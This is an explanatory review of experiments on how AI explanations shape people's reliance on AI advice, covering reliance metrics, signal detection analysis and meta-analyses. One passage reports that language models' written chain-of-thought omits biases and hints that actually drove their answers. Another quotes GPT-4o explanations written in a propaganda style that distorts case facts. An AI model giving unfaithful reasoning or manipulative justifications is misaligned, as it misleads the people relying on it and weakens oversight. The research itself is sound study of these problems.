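# Misleading AI explanations and human discernment in AI-assisted decisions

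## What a misleading explanation is and how experiments measure its effect

Many computer systems advise people but leave the decision to them. For example, a program flags a mole as suspicious and a dermatologist decides whether to remove it, or a chatbot calls a news story false and a reader decides whether to believe it. The system's *advice* is the answer it recommends. An *explanation* is anything it shows to support that advice, such as highlighted words, a heat map over a photograph or a written argument. Such explanations are older than the current wave of AI. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a significant explanation component, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025).

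Designers add explanations for several purposes, which Martens and colleagues say include winning acceptance for a system and revealing its faulty reasoning. These two purposes can conflict, because an explanation that wins acceptance makes people take even wrong advice, which they should reject if the explanation reveals the error. A *misleading explanation* is one that moves people away from the correct answer, or from correct reasons, whatever the intent behind it. Because this definition concerns an effect on people, researchers need an experiment to determine whether an explanation misleads and can't tell just by reading it.

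### The standard experiment

Researchers choose cases whose answers they know and recruit people to judge them one at a time. Each person sees a case and the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, and gives a final answer, which the researchers score against the known one. In a common variant, the person first answers unaided, then sees the advice and may revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers and found this two-step procedure in 20 of them. Four showed the advice from the start, as some papers used both procedures. Twenty of the 22 papers tested lay people or crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay), so their results may not apply to doctors or judges.

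The effect of an explanation is the difference between how people do with explained advice and how they do with the same advice alone. Comparing explained advice with no advice also counts the effect of the advice itself. Suppose people answer 60 of 100 questions correctly on their own, 71 with advice alone, and 72 with explained advice. Explained advice brought 12 more correct answers than no advice, but the explanation added only one of them. Comparing with unaided people can also hide harm. If people had scored 75 with advice alone, the explanation would have lowered their score by three, but 72 would still look like an improvement on 60. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed several earlier experiments by comparing explained advice with advice alone. In one of them, with dermatologists judging skin lesions, explained advice brought no improvement over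 advice alone.

If people follow explained advice more often, even this comparison cannot show whether the content convinced them or the presence of an explanation was enough. The idea that almost any reason will do goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Ellen Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter asked to go ahead of 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier. The experimenter gave no reason, an empty one ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). When the favour was small, meaning that the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty one and 94% when given the real one. When the favour was big, 24% agreed when given no reason, 24% when given the empty one and 42% when given the real one.

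The finding is famous, but the evidence for it is limited. Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, calculates a standard error of 14 points for the 33-point effect of the empty reason. It also describes a partial replication by Folkes in 1985 that did not reproduce the result. In their reply to Folkes, Langer and her co-authors claimed only that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

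*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea in software. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw explanations with some content, including how certain the system was. Trust ratings were about equally high for empty and real explanations, and higher than without explanations on nearly every question. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad, compared with nobody in the group that saw none. With groups of ten, chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as none against four about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence. *My, my, how can I resist you?*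 (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) found some evidence of the opposite effect when people guessed whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none.

Eiband and colleagues concluded that an experiment on explanations should include a group that gets empty ones, as a drug trial includes a placebo group. Whatever the direction of the effect, researchers need this group to attribute a difference to what an explanation contains.

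### Right and wrong advice, sound and unsound explanations

An explanation is *sound* if its statements are true of the case and support the correct answer. Advice can be right or wrong whether or not its explanation is sound, which gives four combinations. One example is the question of whether 91 is a prime number, meaning a number divisible only by 1 and itself. The correct answer is no, because 7 × 13 = 91.

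| | Sound explanation | Unsound explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice: "not prime"** | "7 × 13 = 91." | "91 is divisible by 3." |
| **Wrong advice: "prime"** | "Apart from 1 and 91, only 7 and 13 divide it." | "No number between 1 and 91 divides it." |

Someone who accepts that 91 is "not prime" because 3 supposedly divides it gives the correct answer but has a false belief. An accuracy score would not capture that false belief, which is why the definition of a misleading explanation mentions correct reasons as well as correct answers. Wrong advice can also come with a sound explanation, which gives an attentive reader the means to reject the advice. When both are wrong, the outcome depends largely on how hard the explanation is to check. The statement that 7 × 13 = 91 is a *verifiable* explanation, the property that *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) is named for, because confirming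 it takes one multiplication, which is less work than finding the factors alone. The claim that no number between 1 and 91 divides 91 is harder to check, because the reader has to solve the whole problem to do so.

Soundness is also different from faithfulness. A *faithful* explanation identifies what produced the AI's answer, whether or not the answer is right. Martens and colleagues give the example of a lender's system that cites an applicant's employment stability although the underlying model never uses it. If the applicant's job history is in fact unstable and relevant to the loan, the explanation is sound but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but unsound, as when a heat map accurately shows that an image classifier labelled a dog as a wolf because there was snow in the background. That explanation is still useful, because people can learn from it that the classifier may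 make the same mistake with other snowy pictures. Martens and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions a rejected applicant might ask. A faithful explanation answers why the system denied the credit, while a sound one answers why the applicant is not creditworthy.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that when leading language models wrote out their reasoning before answering ordinary, naturally worded questions, the reasoning left out systematic biases behind their answers. Models trained to think at length were more faithful, but not fully. Researchers disagree about how to count such omissions. One common test adds a hint to the question, such as that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the model switches to that option without mentioning the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not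 Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Even if so, a reader who has only the written reasoning cannot tell that the professor's opinion changed the answer.

An explanation is *logically valid* if its conclusion would have to be true whenever its premises were true. "All odd numbers are prime; 91 is odd; so 91 is prime" is valid, even though its first premise and its conclusion are false. "91 is odd, so it is not prime" is invalid because the conclusion does not follow from the premise, though both are true. Validity depends only on the form of the argument, and the experiments on news headlines vary it separately from truth.

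Persuasiveness is different again because it depends on the audience. A correct proof persuades nobody if nobody can follow it, and the photocopier study suggests that a reason with no content can sometimes persuade people. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, tested people's impressions of an image classifier. Participants significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human eye, regardless of how accurate it had been while they used it. An explanation that makes little sense to people can therefore lead them to distrust good advice, an error that gets less attention than trusting bad advice.

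### Reliance and discernment

*Reliance* is how often a person's final answer agrees with the advice or, where answers lie on a scale, how far the person moves towards it. Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude, so someone may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. *Overreliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *underreliance* means rejecting right advice. *Discernment* is how well a person tells right advice from wrong, which shows in accepting right advice more often than wrong advice or, in studies of headlines, believing true claims more than false ones. Many papers use "appropriate reliance" for the ideal of agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong.

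Simple counts of agreement have a weakness that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, set out to fix. A person who agrees with right advice may have judged it well, or may have held the same opinion before seeing it. So they use the two-step procedure and keep only the cases in which one of the two, the person's first answer or the advice, is right and the other wrong. Two ratios describe what happens next:

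- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR): of the cases where the person started out wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR): of the cases where the person started out right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

A perfect judge would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always adopts the AI's answer scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and someone who never does scores the reverse.

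Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people, who each classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or as fakes written by crowd workers. One group saw only the system's advice, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced that advice. RAIR was 30% with advice alone and 39% with highlighting, a difference on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR was 72% with advice alone and 69% with highlighting, a difference well within the range of chance. They conclude that the explanations reduced underreliance and did not simply make people follow the advice more often whether or not it was correct.

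They also read the 72% as a sign that people could already recognise wrong advice, but their own figures make that doubtful. With two possible answers, people who kept the right one 72% of the time switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, and the same group switched to right advice only 30% of the time. People given advice without an explanation mostly resisted it, whether it was right or wrong. With highlighting, people switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, so the gap grew from less than two points to eight. That is modest evidence that the explanation improved discernment, which RSR alone would not have shown.

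Explanations can also have offsetting effects on the two ratios. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples of similar cases led to higher RAIR than explanations that only marked important features, but lower RSR than no explanation. The examples made people easier to persuade whether the AI was right or wrong.

The strictest standard is *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together score higher than either does alone. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if it meets this standard, and neither of their groups achieved it.

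### One example, several verdicts

A made-up example shows how much these measures can differ for the same behaviour. Suppose there are 100 items with two possible answers each, and the AI is right on 70 of them. With advice alone, people accept right advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 50% of the time. When explanations are added, they accept right advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 70% of the time.

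| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accept right advice | 56 of 70 (80%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Accept wrong advice | 15 of 30 (50%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Gap in acceptance | 30 points | 20 points |
| Reliance | 71% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 71% | 72% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right on only 50 items | 65% | 60% |

With two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer chooses the right one, so accuracy is the right advice people accept plus the wrong advice they reject. That is 56 + 15 = 71 with advice alone and 63 + 9 = 72 with explanations, so the explanations barely changed accuracy. Reliance rose by 13 points, which a company that wants people to use its product might report as a success. But overreliance also rose, from 50% to 70%, and the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong advice shrank by a third.

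In the last row, people behave the same way but the AI is wrong more often. Accuracy then drops from 65% to 60%. The explanations add one correct answer for every ten items the AI gets right and remove two for every ten it gets wrong. They therefore raise accuracy only if the AI is right more than twice as often as it is wrong, which means on more than two thirds of the items.

Researchers often put more wrong advice into an experiment than the system would give in practice, because they want to study errors. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the program that judged hotel reviews was right on 86% of reviews in general but, by design, on only half of those that participants saw. The share of errors that researchers choose partly determines the effect on accuracy that they measure. It has less influence on the separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, although people may grow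 warier if they notice many mistakes.

### Willingness to agree and the ability to tell

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people distinguish a signal from noise, can separate these factors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who check the outputs of AI systems, and Berger and colleagues built on that work to analyse advice. In this model, each piece of advice looks more or less correct to the person receiving it. Right advice looks more correct on average, but impressions vary, so those of right and wrong advice form two overlapping bell curves. The person accepts any advice that looks more correct than some threshold.

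Two numbers describe such a person. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. At zero, the person cannot tell right advice from wrong at all. The response bias, c, gives the position of the threshold. A negative value means that the person leans towards accepting advice and a positive value means a lean towards rejecting it. Both follow from the acceptance rates. If H is the rate for right advice, F the rate for wrong advice, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

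d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In the example, with advice alone, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.50) is 0, so d′ is 0.84 and c is −0.42. With explanations, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.70) is 0.52. Sensitivity falls slightly to 0.76, while c falls to −0.90, so the main change is that people became more willing to agree.

If sensitivity had stayed at 0.84 while people relaxed their threshold until they accepted 90% of right advice, they would have accepted 67% of wrong advice. So of the 20-point rise in overreliance, about 17 points come from greater willingness to agree and only three from a weaker ability to tell right advice from wrong. The raw gap in acceptance would have shrunk from 30 points to 23 even with no loss of sensitivity. A shrinking gap is therefore ambiguous evidence about discernment, particularly when acceptance is already high and acceptance of right advice has little room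 to rise.

The two changes do different damage. Whether greater readiness to agree is harmful at all depends on how often the AI is right and how serious each kind of error is. When the AI is right on 70 items and all errors are equally bad, the best threshold for someone with a d′ of 0.84 is a c of about −1.0, which yields 73 correct answers. People given bare advice were more sceptical than that, and the explanations moved them in the right direction. When the AI is right on only half the items, the best c is zero, and the same shift moves people further from it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. People could in principle correct it if somebody told them how often the AI fails or how serious a failure is.

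A loss of sensitivity has no such remedy. Someone who can no longer tell right advice from wrong can become more suspicious, but will then reject right advice along with the wrong. Lower sensitivity reduces the best score a person can reach at any threshold, unless the AI is so good or so bad that judging each case was already pointless. Explanations cause this loss when they make errors look like correct answers, for example by being equally fluent for both.

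Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar distinction using payoffs. They compare people with an ideal reasoner who knows the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's advice, and who chooses between the two answers. People can fall short by siding with the AI too often or too seldom when they disagree with it, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. They can also side with it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases, which is discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues note in a footnote that the ideal reasoner would gain nothing from an explanation, because it adds no information beyond the case and the advice. An explanation can help people only because, in practice, no one extracts all the information in a case.

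Real participants often follow the AI less than those in the worked example. Berger and colleagues pooled ten data sets on advice without explanations and looked at cases where people's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, so they could partly tell right advice from wrong but mostly kept their own answer. (The acceptance rates of 80% and 50% in the example are higher partly because they include cases where a person would have agreed anyway.) When Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 16 conditions with explanations, taken from four of the data sets, they found no clear overall pattern in either sensitivity or bias. Some individual experiments do show one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1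 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the gain as a sign that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

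## Explained advice on product reviews and law-exam questions

Several early experiments reported that people decide more accurately when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that the AI in these experiments was better at the task than the people it advised, usually by a wide margin. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with explained advice, while the AI was right 87% of the time. People with explained advice would have scored higher by always copying the AI. With a gap that large, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often raises their accuracy, even an explanation that doesn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

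Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. People would gain little accuracy by copying the AI on these items, so explanations can substantially raise accuracy only if they help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Tasks, conditions and pay

Each participant worked on one of three tasks. Two involved judging whether reviews, of beers in one task and books in the other, were mostly positive or mostly negative. The third used questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which have four possible answers and require logical reasoning but no legal knowledge. In pilot studies, unaided people judged 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews correctly and answered 67% of the law-exam questions correctly. The AI was a language model called RoBERTa, which the researchers trained for each task.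 Participants saw either 50 reviews, of which the AI judged 84% correctly (all but eight), or 20 exam questions, of which it answered 65% correctly (all but seven).

About 100 people took part in each condition. One group worked without the AI. The others saw the AI's answer from the start, along with its confidence as a percentage, and differed in what else they saw:

- *Confidence only*: nothing more.
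- *Top answer explained*: an explanation in favour of the AI's answer.
- *Top two explained*: the same, plus an explanation in favour of the answer the AI ranked second. For reviews, that is the opposite verdict.
- *Adaptive*: an explanation of the second answer only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold, and otherwise of the top answer alone.

For reviews, the explanations were coloured highlights in the text. Some came from LIME, a program that estimates how much each word contributed to a classifier's verdict. For comparison, one of the researchers made an expert version of the adaptive condition by picking a short, convincing passage for each verdict. Bansal and colleagues found no program that could write reasonable explanations of the exam questions, so a researcher wrote them all. (Later experiments have language models write such arguments and vary how persuasive they are.)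 For correct answers, the researcher condensed the preparation book's own explanation to at most two sentences. The book has no arguments for wrong answers, so the researcher invented some in the same tone and at the same length, and participants read these whenever the AI was wrong. None of the exam arguments was faithful, because they had nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer.

People earned more for doing better than the AI. Those who judged reviews earned 50 cents for taking part, 5 cents per correct answer and 25 cents for a closing survey. They could also earn a bonus of 50 cents for scoring above 90% or a dollar for scoring above 95%. Someone who copied the AI would score 84% and miss the bonus. Those who answered exam questions earned 30 cents per correct answer, with bonuses of one, two and three dollars for reaching 30%, 50% and 85%. Copying the AI was enough to earn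 the two-dollar bonus, so this scheme discouraged copying less. In all three tasks, people learned after each item whether they had answered correctly.

### Explanations against a confidence score

A later survey of the field, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), gives the average for every condition to the nearest half point.

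| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Confidence only | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| Top answer explained | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
| Top two explained | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| Adaptive, LIME | 88% | 92% | – |
| Adaptive, expert-written | 89.5% | 91% | 70% |

Every group that saw advice achieved complementary performance, beating both unaided people and the AI, but the explanations made no detectable contribution. No condition with explanations differed from the confidence-only condition by more than 1.5 points, which is less than one review in 50. Comparing explanations of the top answer with confidence only gave p-values of 0.24 on beer reviews, 0.22 on book reviews and 0.64 on exam questions. People and the AI were also less closely matched than planned on the exam questions, where unaided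 people scored 58% in the main study, compared with 67% in the pilot.

A null result can mean that an experiment was too small to detect an effect. Based on the spread of individual scores, the difference between two groups has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points on beer reviews and about 3.5 points on exam questions. Any benefit on beer reviews is therefore probably small, but the experiment could have missed a modest benefit on the exam.

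The confidence score was also a hard baseline to beat. For each kind of review, the AI got eight wrong, and seven of those were in the half it was less confident about, so the score alone gave people a good idea of where to be careful. One participant reported accepting the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 85%. Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw advice without a confidence score, so their experiment can't show whether explanations improve on advice alone.

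The adaptive explanations were meant to make people more careful when the AI was unsure. People did agree with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not rise. Even in the half of the reviews where the AI was less confident, it was right on 18 of 25, so people had to reject the seven wrong verdicts without also rejecting the 18 right ones. A counter-argument appeared beside all 25, which gave people little help in telling the wrong verdicts from the right ones. On the exam questions, people who rejected a wrong answer also had to find the right one among the other three.

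### When the AI was wrong

Bansal and colleagues also scored people's decisions separately for right and wrong advice, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. On beer reviews and exam questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's top answer did better than the confidence-only group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The researchers conclude in their abstract that explanations made people more likely to accept advice "regardless of its correctness".

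One of the book reviews illustrates how this could happen. The AI wrongly judged the review positive, with 63% confidence, and people saw the review's most positive sentence highlighted near the beginning. That sentence really was positive, but someone who stopped reading there would miss the negative ending.

The evidence for the general pattern is weaker than the abstract suggests. Bansal and colleagues report significance tests for overall accuracy but not for right and wrong advice separately. The results for wrong advice also come from only eight beer reviews and seven exam questions, which were the same for everyone. More participants would make the averages for those items more precise but could not show whether explanations of other wrong advice would have the same effect.

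The split results for book reviews went the other way. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its top answer were 5% more accurate than the confidence-only group. Their overall average was also 1.5 points higher, so they do not seem to have offset this gain by rejecting correct advice. If the difference is real, explanations improved discernment on this task.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews unaided. After seeing a few obvious errors, participants may have learned to rely on it less, even though the explanations made its advice more convincing. Participants' comments afterwards fit this account. About 30% of those who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for exam questions. One participant wrote that they stopped taking its advice after two incorrect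 answers.

This account has two problems. The confidence-only group saw the same obvious errors and got the same feedback, so learning from the errors could explain why explanations did no harm, but not why people who saw explanations did better. The paper also contradicts itself about how obvious the errors were. According to its discussion, the AI's mistakes overlapped more with people's own on book reviews than on the other tasks, which would make them harder to catch. Chance is a simpler explanation, since the difference was 5% of eight reviews, or less than half a review per person, and nobody tested it.

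### Which explanations people liked

The expert-written explanations were meant to show how much better people would do if explanations were as good as possible. Participants did prefer them. In the adaptive condition, 53% of people who judged beer reviews found the expert-written explanations useful, against 38% for the LIME highlights, and for book reviews the figures were 50% and 40%. Their ratings of the AI's help as a whole followed the same pattern. On the exam questions, 63% called it useful in the adaptive condition and 45% with confidence only. Yet accuracy in those two groups was 70% and 69.5%. Replacing LIME highlights with expert-written ones made no significant difference on either kind of review. (Bansal and colleagues had not planned the analysis of ratings in advance and did not test it for significance.)

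People can have good reasons to like an explanation that does not improve their decisions. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27% for beer reviews and 32% for book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster. Only about 5% of participants who saw explanations and whose comments the researchers analysed used them to check the AI. The figure was 2% for the exam questions, possibly because checking an argument takes so much work. Later cost-benefit accounts of overreliance develop this idea.

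User ratings can even favour the less useful explanation. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and co-authors in which people judged the fat content of meals from photographs. Explanations that showed similar meals helped people identify the AI's errors better than explanations that stated a rule, but people preferred the rules and trusted them more.

### Siding with the AI on the wrong questions

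Guo and colleagues reanalysed the exam questions with their measures of reliance loss and discrimination loss. They found that making people more sceptical, an obvious remedy for accepting too much advice, would have helped very little.

A made-up example shows how they separate the two losses. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on ten questions with two options each, and each of them is right on five. Always siding with the AI, or never doing so, gives five correct answers. An ideal reasoner who knows whom to believe each time gets all ten. Someone who sides with the AI six times can get nine at most, because at least one of those six answers must be wrong. Suppose that this person in fact sides with the AI on four of its right answers and two of its wrong ones, and so gets seven. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance between the simple strategies and the ideal, which is five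 answers here:

reliance loss = (10 − 9) / (10 − 5) = 20%

discrimination loss = (9 − 7) / (10 − 5) = 40%

Bansal and colleagues' participants followed the AI more often than the ideal reasoner would, as the original paper supposed, but this lowered their scores very little. An ideal reasoner who had to follow the AI exactly as often as they did would have scored almost as well as one free to choose. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. That loss was large enough that people, though they outperformed the AI, achieved only a small part of the ideal reasoner's improvement over the simple strategies. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

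On this account, people already followed the AI about as often as they should, so telling them how often it errs would have helped little. They needed help deciding whether to follow it on individual questions. Guo and colleagues suggest explaining when the AI tends to be right and wrong, instead of only describing how it reached its answer.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal reasoner knows. In the main analysis, it learns from the experiment's own data which questions the AI got wrong. No participant could have known this, so the standard is very high. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a less knowledgeable reasoner and came to the same conclusions. Their method also compares the AI's answer with the one a person would give alone. Participants who saw advice never gave an unaided answer, so the reanalysis can only estimate it.

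### Income, reoffending and praise for students

In other experiments, explanations also did little to improve accuracy, but the results differ on whether explanations make people follow the AI more. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues had 300 crowd workers each make 50 predictions. Half of the workers predicted whether a person in census data had a high income, and half predicted whether a criminal defendant had reoffended within two years. The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending. A third of the workers had no AI, a third saw its advice, and a third saw its advice along with a rule that was enough to determine the AI's prediction, whatever the person's other characteristics were.

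In the income task, advice improved accuracy, but explained and unexplained advice did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). In the reoffending task, neither kind of advice detectably changed accuracy. People in both tasks followed right advice more often than wrong advice, so they had some discernment, but explanations did not measurably change how often they followed either. The experiment was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could easily have missed small ones. Complementary performance, meaning a higher score than the AI's on the same cases, was also rare. Only 14 of the 200 people with advice achieved it, and ten of those 14 had seen no explanations.

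In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for the pattern that Bansal and colleagues described, and did find it. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective (for example, crediting the student's effort rather than just saying "good job"). GPT-4 gave the advice, which was right on 16 of the 20 items in each condition. Every participant worked through five conditions: no AI, advice alone, advice with written reasons, advice with highlighted words, and advice with both. No condition included a confidence score.

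| | Tutors, advice alone | Tutors, written reasons | Lay people, advice alone | Lay people, written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 66% | 75% | 76% | 80% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 21% | 16% | 13% | 12% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 73% | 74% | 75% |

Across both groups, written reasons increased overreliance and reduced underreliance (p = 0.004 for each). Highlighting had no significant effect on either, and neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. On the items the AI got wrong, tutors working without it were wrong 52% of the time. Its advice alone raised this to 66%, and advice with written reasons raised it to 75%.

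A rough signal-detection estimate from the tutors' averages suggests that written reasons mostly made them more willing to agree with the AI. Sensitivity (d′) fell only slightly, from 0.41 to 0.34, while response bias (c) moved from −0.62 to −0.84. Agreeing more often did not reduce the tutors' accuracy because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong. If the AI had been right on only half the items and the tutors had behaved the same way, written reasons would have lowered their accuracy from about 57% to 55%. Tutors also spent more time per item with written reasons, about ten seconds compared with six for advice alone.

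Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between the groups to expertise. Across all conditions, tutors followed less wrong advice than lay people but rejected more right advice, and so were less accurate (71% against 75%). But the tutors were no better at the task without the AI, scoring 70% against lay people's 71% after both groups had the same short training. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 against 39. The experiment therefore shows that some groups defer to an AI less than others, but provides little evidence about people who are better at the task. Neither group matched the AI's 80% accuracy in any condition.

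### Pooled results

Meta-analyses combine many experiments, so they can detect effects too small for any single experiment to detect. They usually express an effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If that standard deviation is ten points of accuracy, an effect of 0.1 is a difference of one point.

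Schemmer and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that people with explained advice did considerably better than unaided people, with an effect of 0.59. Compared with advice alone, explained advice had an effect of 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). This second estimate comes from only 11 comparisons with 999 participants. It excludes Bansal and colleagues' data because the meta-analysis counts a confidence score as a kind of explanation, so none of their groups qualifies as having advice alone.

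At least one of the 11 is doubtful. The meta-analysis reports a statistically significant harm from explanations on the reoffending task, with a drop from 63.9% with advice alone to 60% with explanations. But in their own tests, Alufaisan and colleagues found no difference close to significance on that task (p > 0.75 for each).

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, had more data, with 27 articles and 7,706 participants for the comparison with advice alone. The effect was small but statistically significant (0.09, p = 0.02). Haag also rated each experiment's risk of bias, for instance from unclear random assignment or from excluding many participants afterwards. The effect was 0.28 where that risk was high, 0.11 where there were some concerns and 0.05 where it was low, which is not significantly different from zero. The type of explanation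 made no significant difference. However, Haag included only explanations that mark important features, show similar examples or describe what would change the AI's verdict, so the result may not apply to written arguments like those for the exam questions.

Explanations can help on some tasks even when their average effect is near zero. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people without expertise inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. Those with explained advice identified defective products more precisely than those with unexplained advice, and were no slower (4.5 seconds per image against 4.6). Explanations can also mislead people while barely changing overall accuracy, as Chen and colleagues' written reasons did by making wrong advice more convincing. Both meta-analyses pool overall accuracy. To find out how common this problem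 is, a meta-analysis would have to pool results for right and wrong advice separately.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments to test whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. On average, the combinations did significantly worse, according to an article from MIT Sloan, where Malone teaches. Combinations were more likely to succeed on tasks where people alone were better than the AI. The complementary performance of Bansal and colleagues' participants is therefore unusual, and explanations gave them no detectable help in achieving it.

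*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds that experiments often give people too little opportunity to learn how to work with the AI, and calls for designs that include such learning. Too little learning may well explain some of the poor results. But Bansal and colleagues and Alufaisan and colleagues both told participants after every item whether they had answered correctly, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in either experiment.

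## More persuasive wording for the same advice

A language model can justify the same prediction in a plain paragraph or in a sales pitch. If explanations mislead people by being persuasive, the sales pitch should lead them to accept more wrong predictions, even though the case and the prediction are the same. Three of the researchers behind the experiment on income and reoffending have since tested this. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online. Half predicted whether a person in US census data had a high income, and half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Within each task, four groups of 40 people differed in what else they saw:

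- *Prediction alone*: nothing more.
- *Neutral*: an explanation that GPT-4o wrote when the researchers simply asked for one.
- *Mildly persuasive*: an explanation written to the instruction "using a persuasive style".
- *Extremely persuasive*: an explanation in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

The researchers used only cases in which GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three instructions, so the advice stayed constant. Average length and reading level were also similar.

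The strongest instruction, however, changed what the explanation claimed as well as how it sounded. One student's parents had finished high school but gone no further. The neutral explanation left this out, the mildly persuasive one treated it as a handicap that the student was overcoming, and the extreme one cited it as evidence of a family "that values education". The extreme explanation ended by calling any doubt "a baseless attack on this student's evident potential".

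Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had answered correctly. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that reliance would rise and accuracy would fall as explanations became more persuasive.

Neither prediction held. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44), although an experiment of this size could easily miss a difference of two or three points. Reliance did differ (p = 0.03), but only neutral explanations raised it significantly compared with predictions alone (p = 0.03). The increase with mildly persuasive explanations was not significant (p < 0.09), and reliance tapered off with extreme ones. Marusich and colleagues suggest that people may not have found the extreme explanations convincing. They report no significant difference among the three kinds of explanation, so the tapering could be due to chance.

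To see why people followed GPT-4o more without becoming more accurate, the researchers looked separately at its right and wrong predictions. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and they report no significance test for it. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, most clearly when they saw no explanation. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. Bansal and colleagues reported a similar pattern for reviews and exam questions.

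This may mean that explanations weakened discernment, but unchanged accuracy is poor evidence for that. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If explanations made people accept five percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions, they would gain 3.5 correct answers per hundred and lose 1.5, a net gain of two that the experiment could not reliably detect.

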